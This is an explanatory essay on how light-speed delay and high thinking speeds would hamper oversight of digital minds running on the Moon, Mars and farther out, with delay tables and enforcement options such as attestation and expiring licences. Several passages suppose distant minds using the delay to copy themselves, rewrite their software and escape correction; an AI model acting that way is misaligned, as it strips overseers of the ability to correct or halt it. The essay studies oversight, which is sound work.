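# Light-speed delay and the oversight of fast digital minds far from Earth

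## Fast minds, distant computers and the problem of overseeing them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an AI system or an emulated human brain, which is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. A digital mind would be easy to copy, and it could run as fast as its hardware allowed, which might be far faster than a human brain. Both properties would make such minds hard to govern even nearby. Governing them on the Moon or Mars would be harder still, because no message travels faster than light. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could live through weeks while a question travels from Mars to Earth and the answer comes back. Anyone on Earth who had to hold such minds to agreed rules would be relying on outdated information, and the minds would have had plenty of time to do other things.

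Digital minds could run faster than brains because their hardware is faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly a hundred metres a second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in a wire travel at a good fraction of the speed of light. The brain's speed is therefore not an upper limit for digital minds, though the difference in hardware doesn't make them ten million times faster, since a chip may need many steps to reproduce one step of the brain's work, and electricity and cooling cost money. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021), an essay on what would follow if people could exist as software, puts the possible gain at "perhaps" thousands or millions of times, which shows how loose such estimates are.

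The speedup, s, is how many times faster than a human a digital mind thinks. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by s, which is the time a human would need to do the same amount of thinking. At a speedup of 1,000, a digital mind does 1,000 days of thinking, or a little under three years' worth, in one day of clock time. The word "subjective" doesn't imply that the mind feels anything. Karnofsky assumes that his digital people are conscious, but the calculations are the same if they aren't.

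Light time is the time a signal takes to travel one way at the speed of light, c, so over a distance d it is d/c. The round trip, 2d/c, is the shortest possible wait between a question and its answer. For a mind at the far end with a speedup of s, the wait in subjective time is s times 2d/c. The Moon is about 384,400 km away, so the round trip takes 2.6 seconds. A person on Earth who called someone there would notice an awkward gap before each reply. For a digital mind on the Moon with a speedup of 1,000, the same gap would last 43 subjective minutes.

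The main concern for people on Earth is how much distant minds can do before a reply reaches them. The wait might not bother a mind, which could slow itself down or pause until the reply came, and Karnofsky expects digital people to run slowly at times simply to save money. But a mind that wants to use the 43 minutes can do so. Ten thousand such minds would get through about 7,100 hours of work between question and answer, or three and a half years of full-time work for one person.

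### The overseer and its rules

The overseer is the person, institution or AI system that checks the distant minds against agreed rules and can order a change. It could be a government agency, a treaty body, or the company that owns the machines. It might want to enforce rights for the minds, for example, or limits on the pace of economic growth. Karnofsky worries that if whoever owns a server may run anything on it, owners could copy people, experiment on the copies and force them to work, so he wants basic rights for digital people, with effective enforcement. He also expects easy copying to speed up economic growth enormously, perhaps until the economy doubles every year or every month. People who don't copy themselves would have reason to want a say in how fast that happens.

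A cap on the number of running minds would serve either purpose, and it makes a good test case because it seems simple. Suppose an agreement lets a computing centre on the Moon run at most 10,000 digital minds at once. A copy in storage does no thinking, so presumably it doesn't count. But Karnofsky imagines temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a very slow and cheap existence, and it is unclear whether a mind running at a hundredth of human speed should count as a whole mind under the cap. The cap also doesn't limit the total amount of thinking. At a speedup of 1,000, 10,000 minds do as much thinking as ten million people, so the agreement might need to limit speed as well.

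Suppose the centre's operators break the agreement and start 5,000 extra copies. If the machines on the Moon report this at once, the news reaches Earth in 1.3 seconds, and an order to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to get back. But no human institution responds instantly. The response time is the round trip plus the time the overseer needs to notice, decide and send an order. If a duty officer and a committee do all this in one hour, which would be quick, each extra copy has had 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, of thinking time. The light delay adds only 43 minutes to this. At the Moon's distance, then, most of the delay comes from the overseer, and better organisation could remove much of it. Farther out, light time makes up a growing share of the delay, and no reorganisation can shorten it.

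The overseer has three ways to enforce its cap. The first is remote attestation, in which a computer sends signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running so that someone far away can check the count. The second is stopping the machine, either with a command that takes effect when it arrives or with an expiring licence, a signed permission to run that lapses unless Earth renews it. The third is continued watching, which means following what the minds do over months and years and ordering corrections well short of a halt. Distance weakens each of these differently. Attestation evidence describes the machine as it was when the signal left, and the machine may have changed by the time a stop command reaches it. An expiring licence needs no signal from Earth at the moment of halting.

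### Where the idea came from

The idea that space would seem larger to fast minds predates all the current plans for computers around the Moon. Jacob Cannell described it in a 2011 post on the "subjective speed of light". He calculated that for a mind a million times faster than a human, light would travel only 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner, and he expected cultures to drift apart as a result.

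Keith Henson reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Henson had been active in the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space after the Apollo programme, but he had come to doubt that uploaded humans would want them. He used human reaction times to estimate the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles a second. Ordinary computer hardware runs a million times faster, so he used that figure as his speedup. If people will tolerate a gap of two subjective seconds in conversation, then at that speedup they must all live within 300 metres of one another. He pictured communities of up to 28 million uploaded people in spheres 300 metres across, at the bottom of the ocean, where the water would cool them. As evidence that this trend had already begun, he quoted the technologist Kevin Slavin on trading firms that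 moved into hollowed-out buildings in Lower Manhattan, next to where the internet cables surface, to save a few microseconds.

Some of Henson's longer delays are wrong. He gives a subjective round trip to the Moon of two months, but 2.6 seconds times a million is 30 days. He gives 2,169 years for the far side of the Earth's orbit, but the correct figure is about 63. His argument still holds, because 63 years is far too long to wait for an answer if the people at the two ends are to run anything jointly.

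Cannell and Henson both concluded that fast minds would turn inwards and leave space mostly alone. Tim Freeman replied beneath Henson's essay that organised communities might well stay small, but that computers would still spread through space, under the control of "squabbling fiefdoms", as long as some communities produced offshoots that went on to produce more. One group that prefers to leave is enough to start this. Karnofsky worried that a community of digital people could program its surroundings to reset whenever certain things changed, such as who held power. Outsiders could in principle undo this by hacking or destroying the server, he noted, but by then it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

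### Computers off Earth in late 2026

No digital mind of the kind described here operates beyond Earth today. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI programs that have run in orbit are small or do one narrow job. Companies and space agencies have put a modest number of capable computers into low Earth orbit, within about 2,000 km of the ground, and have announced plans for many more.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists early examples of computing hardware in space: a European satellite, Φsat-1, whose onboard AI discarded cloudy pictures to save radio bandwidth, and commercial computers that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NASA ran on the International Space Station. In 2025 the American start-up Starcloud flew a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor used for AI in data centres on Earth, and trained a small language model called NanoGPT on it,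 according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Starcloud отправит ИИ-модуль на лунную орбиту на борту космического аппарата Firefly Aerospace* (2026). Google also has an experimental satellite in orbit. According to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, it makes simple requests to Google's Gemini model while researchers test how well four of the company's own AI chips hold up in space.

For an overseer, the most useful results come from two satellites that Li and colleagues describe, BUPT-1 and BUPT-2. Measurements from BUPT-1 showed that heat and stored energy limit how much computing it can do, whatever the chip's rated speed. On BUPT-2, engineers replaced application software from the ground. Sending only the parts that had changed cut transmission time by 57% on average, every update arrived correct, and the engineers could return to the earlier version. So people on the ground can already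 change what a computer in orbit runs. But these engineers owned the machine, and it had no preferences about its software, which made this a much easier case than changing the software of a population of minds that might object.

The largest plan is Starmind, SpaceX's proposed system of up to one million data-centre satellites. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in January 2026. An FCC notice (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full power of its star. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The objectors raised the risk of collisions and of satellites that fail to dispose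 of themselves safely. The approval allows orbits between 500 and 1,002 km up and as much as 250 kW of power per satellite, and SpaceX will forfeit it if the company has launched no satellites by 25 November 2033 (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

That deadline is a long way off, though SpaceX plans to beat it easily. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first satellite in 2027, carrying a space-hardened Nvidia rack of 72 AI processors. He reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030; the company's record for a whole year is 165. There are also doubts about the cost. Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated in *Orbital Data Centers* that, under his assumptions, building and launching such satellites would have to cost a total of $250 to $1,000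 per kilogram to compete with data centres on the ground. The current list price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times that, not including the satellite. He thinks that processing data already in space is a more credible early use than general computing for customers on Earth. SpaceX is betting on cheaper launches, which could change his conclusion.

Distance would hardly hinder oversight of even a complete Starmind. A signal takes less than seven milliseconds to travel to a satellite 1,002 km overhead and back, which is less than seven seconds of thinking for a mind sped up 1,000 times.

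Delay begins to matter at the Moon, where the projects are all still plans. Firefly Aerospace (2026), a Texas company that builds lunar landers, has fitted a small Nvidia module to telescopes that will photograph the Moon from orbit. It has moved its target date from late 2026 to no earlier than 2027. Its next mission is to carry Starcloud's computing payload, SC-1L, no earlier than 2028, a date the company repeated in November. The carrier craft will first deliver a lander and relay its signals. SC-1L will then process data from the craft's own vision system in lunar orbit and send the results to Earth. Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, calls it a prototype data centre, while Firefly Aerospace says it will test the core capabilities of a future one. One payload on a shared spacecraft is still some way from a place where minds could live.

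SpaceX's plans for the Moon go well beyond that but are much less developed so far. In its filing before going public, the company said it intends to build factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites from lunar raw materials (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). An electromagnetic launcher would then throw the satellites into space without rockets. None of this can start without power, freight and a link to Earth. NASA plans to build up all three on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, and in November it picked SpaceX and seven other companies to compete for up to $10 billion of delivery contracts. SpaceX would still ship the chips from Earth. As long as it does, an overseer could count them before launch, which is much easier than counting the minds that later run on them.

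## Choosing a speed for the minds

Planners have to multiply every signal delay by the speedup of the distant minds to get the subjective wait. If their estimate of the speedup is ten times too high, every wait comes out ten times too long, and the overseer might give up on rules that would have worked. An estimate that is too low is worse, because the overseer would count on time it doesn't have. There is no emulated brain to time, so the estimates come from present AI systems and from arguments about what hardware could do.

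### How fast AI systems write today

Language models write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of a word, according to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest ability score in early November 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models. It wrote 89 tokens, or about 67 words, a second. Most other leading models wrote between 50 and 140 tokens a second. The fastest on the list, a small model called Celeris-1, wrote 1,581 tokens a second.

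People read, speak and type much more slowly. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Speech typically runs at 140 to 180 words a minute, according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*. Skilled typists type 40 to 80 words a minute, and most knowledge workers type closer to 40, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026).

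Special hardware widens the gap. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that in August a few customers got access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second on chips from the American firm Cerebras. Cerebras (2026) claims more than 4,400 tokens a second for its newest machine, the CS-4, running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. Both figures come from the companies selling the service or hardware.

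| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading (238 words/min) | Multiple of speech (160 words/min) | Multiple of typing (40 words/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 17 | 25 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (maximum) | 750 | 140 | 210 | 840 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 300 | 440 | 1,800 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 (maker's figure) | 4,400 | 830 | 1,200 | 5,000 |

The same model can thus have a speedup of 17 or 100, depending on which human activity it is compared with. None of the three activities is thinking, and there is no agreed figure for how fast people think. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that in each, people determine the outcome at about 10 bits of information a second. Others contest that figure, and speech alone carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages,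 according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The choice of human yardstick therefore changes the estimated speedup by a factor of four to six.

Writing speed also doesn't account for the time a system spends on other things. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports Cerebras's own results on GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. Ultrafast writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but it completed these tasks only 5.6 times as fast. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) lists other steps that take time, including processing the input, calling tools and waiting for outside systems. If Ultrafast wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 11.5% of the original time went to steps that the faster chips didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast writing would then have made the tasks only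 8.7 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

Then there is quality. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL writes 428 tokens a second, but it scores 14 on the index where Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60. Strong models can also need a great many words to reach an answer. At its highest setting Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model on the list, takes 627 seconds before it begins to reply. If it reasons at the speed at which it writes, it gets through about 44,000 words in that time, which would take a person three hours to read. A human expert might reach the same answer after far fewer words, and in that case a comparison of words per second flatters the machine. (An expert might also never reach it.)

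These speeds are for one copy. Ten copies with a speedup of 100 do as much total thinking as one copy with a speedup of 1,000, but the single fast copy can follow one line of argument ten times further in the same time.

### Estimates for brain-like minds

For a mind that works like a brain, the estimates of the speedup all have the form f/N. Here f is the clock rate of the hardware, in basic steps per second, and N is the number of those steps it needs to do one second's worth of human thinking.

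Henson's clock rate for the brain, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, amounts to setting N at 200, assuming that hardware can match each of the brain's steps in one clock cycle. A 200 MHz chip, which he rightly calls slow, then gives his million-fold speedup. He thinks the limit may be 100 times higher. The speedup depends heavily on the one-cycle assumption, which requires circuits that update the whole brain at once, with no processor handling several neurons in turn.

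Jacob Cannell made much the same assumption. He took a neuron's limit to be 1,000 firings a second, so he assumed that hardware copying the brain's layout would need 1,000 cycles for a second of thought. At a billion cycles a second, that is again a speedup of a million. To reach a speedup of a billion, he supposed that a better design would need only 100 cycles for a second of thought and would run at 100 GHz, more than ten times faster than the fastest processors he knew of. He conceded that this would probably take three-dimensional chips and a breakthrough in wiring.

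The economist Robin Hanson (not to be confused with Henson) is much more generous to the brain in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". In the chapter *Scales*, he notes that a real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, whereas the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even allowing 10,000 circuit cycles to compute a single neuron's firing, he gets a speedup of about a million.

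| Estimate | Clock rate (f) | Cycles per second of human thought (N) | Speedup (f/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henson | 200 MHz | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Cannell, nearer term | 1 GHz | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cannell, further off | 100 GHz | 100 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Hanson | 670 GHz | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |

Three of the four agree on roughly a million, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Henson and Hanson differ by a factor of 2,500 over how much work a second of thought takes, and they reach about the same speedup only because Hanson assumes a much faster clock. He uses the switching speed of a single record-breaking transistor, but a working chip has to pass signals through many transistors in each cycle. On an ordinary 2 GHz chip, Hanson's 500,000 cycles per second of thought would give a speedup of 4,000. The right value of N is unknown because nobody knows how much detail of the brain an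 emulation would have to reproduce.

Hanson's more useful idea is that people would buy speed. Neurons work in parallel, so a slow emulation can have each processor simulate many neurons in turn. To double the speed, its owner doubles the number of processors and halves the share of each. Cost therefore rises in proportion to speed until the work can't be divided any further. Hanson calls this the "top cheap" speed and thinks it is at least a million times human speed, unless energy and cooling lower it. Below it, one mind at a speedup of 1,000 costs about the same as 1,000 minds at human speed, so the buyer chooses whichever suits the job.

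Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, partly because two ems at that speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 km of each other. At that distance, about the size of a city, the round trip takes a tenth of a subjective second. He expects managers and programmers to run faster than others, and speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart. If he is right, a distant population would not have a single value of s, and the overseer should worry most about its fastest members.

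In the current AI market, prices rise faster than speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and the speed advantage later fell below two times. Even so, fast mode made up about 80% of SemiAnalysis' own AI spending in April. Anthropic may simply have charged what customers would pay, so the price may not reflect the cost of providing the speed. But the example suggests that people will pay a large premium for faster thought, and an overseer should take that part of Hanson's picture most seriously.

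### Power, heat and size

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine exactly as efficient as the brain would need 20 kW to run a mind at 1,000 times human speed and 20 MW at a million times. Henson assumes hardware 1,000 times as efficient as the brain, which would cut the power for a million-fold mind to 20 kW. The FCC allows each Starmind satellite 250 kW, enough for 12 minds at 1,000 times human speed with brain-like efficiency, or at a million times if Henson's hardware is ever built.

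All of that power turns into heat. Henson's undersea communities could shed it easily, since one litre of water a second, warming by about 5°C, carries off 20 kW. A reader of his essay pointed out that space has no such water. In orbit, heat can leave only as radiation, and a surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. One 20 kW mind therefore needs at least 44 square metres of radiating surface, or a 22-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides, and somewhat more if sunlight falls on it. Ten thousand such minds need about 0.22 square kilometres of panels, roughly 30 football pitches. Hotter panels can be much smaller, because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. At 127°C, the same panel sheds about three times as much heat. Fast minds in space are still possible, but the panels make each one large and expensive, and a telescope could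 see them.

Signal delay has the opposite effect, because it slows large machines more than small ones. Hanson calculates that in a machine the size of a brain, signals at half the speed of light would arrive between one million and 300 million times sooner than they do in the head, depending on the nerve fibre. This advantage shrinks in proportion to the machine's width. In a data hall 150 metres across, about 1,000 times the width of a brain, signals would arrive only about 1,250 times sooner than they do along the brain's fastest fibres. A mind sped up 1,000 times could thus just about fit in a building, while a speedup of a million would need a machine no bigger than a head that gives off at least 20 kW of heat.

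Present hardware is a long way from that. Er explains that moving data, more than arithmetic, limits how fast large models run, which is why Cerebras keeps a model's data on chips the size of a dinner plate. Even so, data takes at least two microseconds to pass between those chips in the CS-4. To a mind with a speedup of 1,000, that is two subjective milliseconds, which is negligible. With a speedup of a million, each crossing would take two subjective seconds, and a mind that needed several crossings for every thought could not run at that speed.

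Cannell's billionfold mind runs into this limit, and a billion is not a useful speedup to plan with. He wrote that light would cover 3 cm per clock cycle, but at his 100 GHz the distance is 3 mm. Light would travel only 30 cm in a subjective second. He concluded that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer. Even there, a signal could cross the machine only about once per subjective second, while the fastest fibres in a brain could carry one across it hundreds of times. The mind would also draw 20 MW on Henson's optimistic efficiency.

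### Whether the time is felt

Whether a fast mind on the Moon experiences a 43-minute silence after each question depends on felt duration, which is how long an experience seems to last to whoever is having it. Philosophers disagree about what felt duration is and whether it matters.

One view is that a pain that seems to last longer is worse for that reason. A mind with a speedup of 1,000 that suffers for an hour of clock time would then suffer about as much as a person would in six weeks. But it is unclear what makes a pain seem longer. It might be the number of distinct moments the mind perceives, the amount it thinks, or the length it would report if asked. These measures can disagree even in people, since a dull week can drag while it lasts and then leave almost nothing to remember. A sceptic can also accept that the fast mind does more processing in an hour and still ask why that should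 mean more suffering, rather than the same suffering computed faster. The answer matters for any rule that protects the minds themselves, because it affects how urgent it is to stop their mistreatment, but it doesn't affect a cap on their number.

Cannell had assumed that a fast mind would find distance intolerable, and several of his readers raised the more practical objection that it could simply wait. One said that if he got bored watching a bullet cross the room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Another argued that impatience depends more on how long a mind expects to last and how far ahead it can plan than on how fast it thinks. Waiting would also be cheap, because slowing down saves money until storing the mind in memory costs more than running it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate of that point as a ten-billionth of human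 speed, at which a year would pass in about three subjective milliseconds.

These replies considerably weaken the claim that fast minds would stay at home. They should not reassure an overseer, because even a program with no feelings could use the 43 minutes to copy itself, rewrite its software and persuade its neighbours to do the same. Overseers should therefore count consequential steps, meaning actions that change what Earth will find when its answer arrives or what Earth can still undo. Subjective time is a fair proxy for this number only when the steps consist mostly of thought.

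### Fast thought and slow action

Suppose a step takes h hours of thinking at human speed and w hours of waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. A mind with speedup s finishes the step in h/s + w hours, so during a response time T it can finish T/(h/s + w) steps, one after another. As s grows, that number approaches T/w.

If a software change needs eight hours of human thought and a ten-minute test, a person who never slept could make about three a day. A mind running at 100 times human speed could make 97, one at 1,000 times could make 137, and one at a million times could make 144. Most of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase. Without the test, the mind at 1,000 could make 3,000 changes a day and the mind at a million could make three million. Speed therefore matters far more for planning, arguing, persuading or writing untested code than for work that must repeatedly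 wait on the outside world. Hanson imagines very fast individuals who spend their whole subjective lives building one software system. A 40-year working life would take two weeks at 1,000 times human speed, or 21 minutes at a million, and an inspector would see only the finished product.

The ceiling applies to a mind working on one project at a time. A commenter on Henson's essay noted that someone who thinks 1,000 times faster can keep 1,000 projects going and never be idle. Waiting for tests limits such a mind only if there are too few machines to run them. A careful overseer would therefore ask what the minds have to wait for and how many of those things can happen at once.

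For a cap on the number of running minds, spare hardware and bandwidth matter more than s. Cannell guessed that a mind would take up about 10^14 bytes. The CS-4 can move data in and out at 7.2 terabits a second, so copying one mind would take just under two minutes, however fast it thinks. If every mind in a centre had such a link, the population could double in two minutes, but only if there were idle machines to hold the copies, and faster thinking doesn't add machines. An inspector might also find it easier to count spare hardware and bandwidth than to count minds.

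Physical work is slower still. A factory must cut, heat and assemble things, and a rocket takes about three days to reach the Moon even if the minds aboard experience the trip as eight years. Hanson accepts this for his own ems. He says running faster than humans should not by itself speed up growth very much, and he bases his estimate that the em economy doubles every few weeks partly on the time factories need to duplicate their own mass. He also thinks slow transport would hugely discourage space travel. *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch's interview with Hanson, quotes the book's claim that its whole story happens on Earth for this reason. But a mind that can be switched off for the journey would not experience the delay, and it would run as fast as before on arrival.

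Small bodies are the one exception to the slowness of physical things, because they move quickly. Hanson calculates that an em with a speedup of 1,000 would feel comfortable in a body about a millimetre tall. Swarms of tiny machines might do delicate work, such as repairing or rewiring a computer, at something like the speed of the minds that control them, but they could not launch a rocket or smelt a tonne of metal any sooner.

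### Three working values

A speedup of 100 requires almost no new technology. The best general model of November 2026 already writes 100 times as fast as an office worker types, and Ultrafast writes 140 times as fast as people read. Minds would reach this speedup on whole tasks only if they rarely waited for tools and didn't need many more words than a person to do the same work, and neither is generally true yet. A speedup of 100 is the value to use for AI systems of the present kind, and the minimum an overseer should plan for.

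Hanson thinks a speed of 1,000 times human would be typical. To reach it, an AI model as able as today's best would have to run at about the speed claimed for the CS-4. Emulated brains would need hardware about as efficient as the brain, using 20 kW per mind, in a machine no larger than a building. Ordinary clock rates would be enough even if a second of thought took 500,000 cycles. No physical limit prevents this speed, and people would have commercial reasons to pay for it. Most of the calculations below therefore use 1,000 and assume that no agreement has set a lower limit.

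A speedup of a million would require several demanding conditions to be met at once. A second of human thought would have to take only a thousand or so clock cycles, or clocks would have to run hundreds of times faster than they do now. The whole mind would have to fit into roughly the volume of a head, on hardware 1,000 times as efficient as the brain, and cooling would have to remove 20 kW of heat from that volume. Each of these is conceivable, and Henson, Cannell and Hanson all thought a millionfold speedup feasible. An overseer can assume that speed when testing a plan for weaknesses, but a plan that fails only at that speed may still be worth having.

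## Working out the delay from the Moon to the outer solar system

The subjective wait for an answer over a distance d is s × 2d/c. With working values of 100, 1,000 and a million for s, we need only the distance.

Astronomers measure distances between planets in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. Light travels one AU in 8.3 minutes, so each AU between Earth and a distant mind adds 16.6 minutes to the round trip. For a mind with a speedup of 1,000, those 16.6 minutes are equivalent to eleven and a half days.

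### From the Moon to Voyager 1

Mars is the awkward case, because its distance from Earth changes so much. Arlot, in *The Distances from the Planets to the Earth*, gives 0.372 AU at the nearest and 2.671 AU at the farthest, so the round trip takes between 6 and 44 minutes. It is tempting to take the midpoint, 25 minutes, as the average, but the true average is higher. Stockman, Monroe and Cordner (2019), in *Venus is not Earth's closest neighbor*, treated the planets' orbits as circles around the same centre, with radii r₁ and r₂. Over a long enough time every angle θ between two planets, as seen from the Sun, is equally likely, so the average distance is

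(1/π) ∫₀^π √(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos θ) dθ

When Earth and Mars are at a right angle as seen from the Sun, they are 1.82 AU apart, well beyond the 1.52 AU midpoint between their closest and farthest distances. Mars is farther away than that half the time. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Venus Is Not the Earth's Closest Planetary Neighbor* gives an average distance of 1.693 AU for Mars. The real orbits aren't quite circular, but that makes little difference. Cosmic Reflections' *Mercury, Our Nearest Planetary Neighbor* reports a mean of 1.711 AU, calculated with US Naval Observatory software for every day from May 2019 to January 2045. Either average gives a round trip of about 28 minutes.

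The delay is easier to work out for the outer planets. Their orbits are so much larger than Earth's that their average distance from Earth is only slightly more than their distance from the Sun. JPL's *Solar System Sizes and Distances* lists the distances from the Sun. Jupiter, for instance, is 5.2 AU from the Sun and on average 5.25 AU from Earth.

Voyager 1, the NASA probe launched in 1977, is a useful marker for distances beyond the planets. On 18 November 2026 it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, according to EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026).

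| Place | Distance | Round trip | Subjective wait at s = 100 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.56 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars, nearest | 0.372 AU | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 4.3 days | 12 years |
| Mars, average | 1.71 AU | 28 minutes | 2 days | 20 days | 54 years |
| Mars, farthest | 2.671 AU | 44 minutes | 3.1 days | 31 days | 84 years |
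| Jupiter, average | 5.25 AU | 87 minutes | 6.1 days | 61 days | 166 years |
| Saturn, average | 9.57 AU | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 110 days | 303 years |
| Neptune, average | 30.07 AU | 8.3 hours | 35 days | 347 days | 951 years |
| Voyager 1 | 173.14 AU | 48 hours | 200 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |

The signal delay to Mars varies by a factor of seven, and the planet takes about 13 months to go from its nearest point to its farthest. A rule that gave digital minds there ten subjective days to answer a question from Earth might work one year and be impossible to meet the next, so any deadline has to allow for the longest distance.

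The round-trip delay to Voyager 1 keeps growing. The Vanguard USA gives the probe's speed as nearly 61,000 km/h, which adds about an hour to the round trip every year. NASA still operates the probe, and switched off one of its instruments in April to save power. A two-day round trip is tolerable because Voyager does almost nothing unplanned between commands. Delay becomes a problem when a system at the far end can do a lot on its own, which is why the formula includes s.

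The table also assumes a single question. An inquiry usually takes several, because the answer to one suggests the next. Ten questions to Mars, asked one after another at the average distance, take 4.7 hours of signal travel, or nearly 200 subjective days at a speedup of 1,000. An investigator who sends all ten at once gets the answers in 28 minutes but can't use one answer to choose the next question.

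### Henson's figures and the 300-metre limit

Applying the formula reveals more errors in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Henson says that at a speedup of a million, a signal's round trip between opposite sides of the Earth would feel like three days. A signal that follows the surface there and back covers about 40,000 km, which takes two-fifteenths of a second by his own calculation. A million times that is about a day and a half. His figure for the Moon is also twice what it should be, so he may have doubled a distance that already covered both directions.

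That doesn't explain his figure of 2,169 years for the far side of the Earth's orbit. At his speedup, a wait that long would need a 19-hour round trip, to a point about 69 AU away, more than twice as far as Neptune. His longest delay is correct, though, since a signal takes 20 years, or 20 million subjective years, to reach a spacecraft ten light-years away and return.

His 300-metre limit for a community that talks in real time is correct too, and it comes from turning the formula round. If the longest pause people will accept in conversation is g subjective seconds, the greatest distance between them is

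d = c × g / 2s

With Henson's two seconds for g, a speedup of 1,000 gives 300 km and a speedup of 100 gives 3,000 km. Hanson's 15 km follows from the same formula with a much stricter g. The Moon is too far away by Henson's test even for people at ordinary speed, since the signal's round trip is half a second too long.

Henson got his figure of 28 million minds by spreading them in a single layer over a sphere, 100 per square metre. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the sphere's diameter tenfold, and so cuts its area and the size of the community a hundredfold. The community could have 2.8 billion members at 100,000 times human speed but only 2,800 at 100 million times, and Henson joked about a "physics-enforced oligarchy".

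The limit is weak because it concerns conversation, and people have belonged to the same state without being able to converse. Letters between a capital and its colonies once took months. But the limit does bear on who the distant minds will mostly talk to. Two machines 300 km apart on the Moon can exchange about 1,280 messages in the time it takes to send one question to Earth and receive an answer. On Mars, at its average distance, they can exchange about 850,000. This ratio depends only on the distances, so running the minds more slowly doesn't change it. A community on Mars could raise a proposal, debate it and settle it before anyone on Earth could comment on the first draft.

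### The overseer's own time

So far the overseer has answered instantly, which no overseer does. If T is the time the overseer needs to notice, decide and send an order, the subjective response time is

s × (2d/c + T)

Both terms have the same multiplier, so speeding the minds up makes light and human slowness worse in equal proportion. Which term is larger depends only on the distance and on T. The two are equal when 2d/c = T, that is, at a distance of

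d = cT/2

The overseer causes most of the delay out to the distance where a signal's round trip takes as long as the overseer's response, and light travel causes most of it beyond that. For an overseer who needs an hour, this distance is 3.6 AU, which falls between Mars at its farthest from Earth and Jupiter at its closest. For one who needs a day, it is 87 AU, nearly three times as far out as Neptune. A human institution that takes a day to act therefore causes most of the delay everywhere among the planets.

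The next table shows the subjective response time for minds with a speedup of 1,000. The first column of results assumes an overseer on Earth, perhaps an AI system, that is as fast as the minds and thinks for one subjective hour (3.6 seconds of clock time) before acting.

| Place | T = 3.6 seconds | T = 1 hour | T = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.7 hours | 42 days | 2.7 years |
| Mars, average | 20 days | 61 days | 2.8 years |
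| Jupiter, average | 61 days | 102 days | 2.9 years |
| Neptune, average | 347 days | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Voyager 1 | 5.5 years | 5.6 years | 8.2 years |

In the right-hand column, moving the minds from the Moon to Mars adds only 2% to the delay, so an official should worry more about meeting only once a day than about the distance to Mars.

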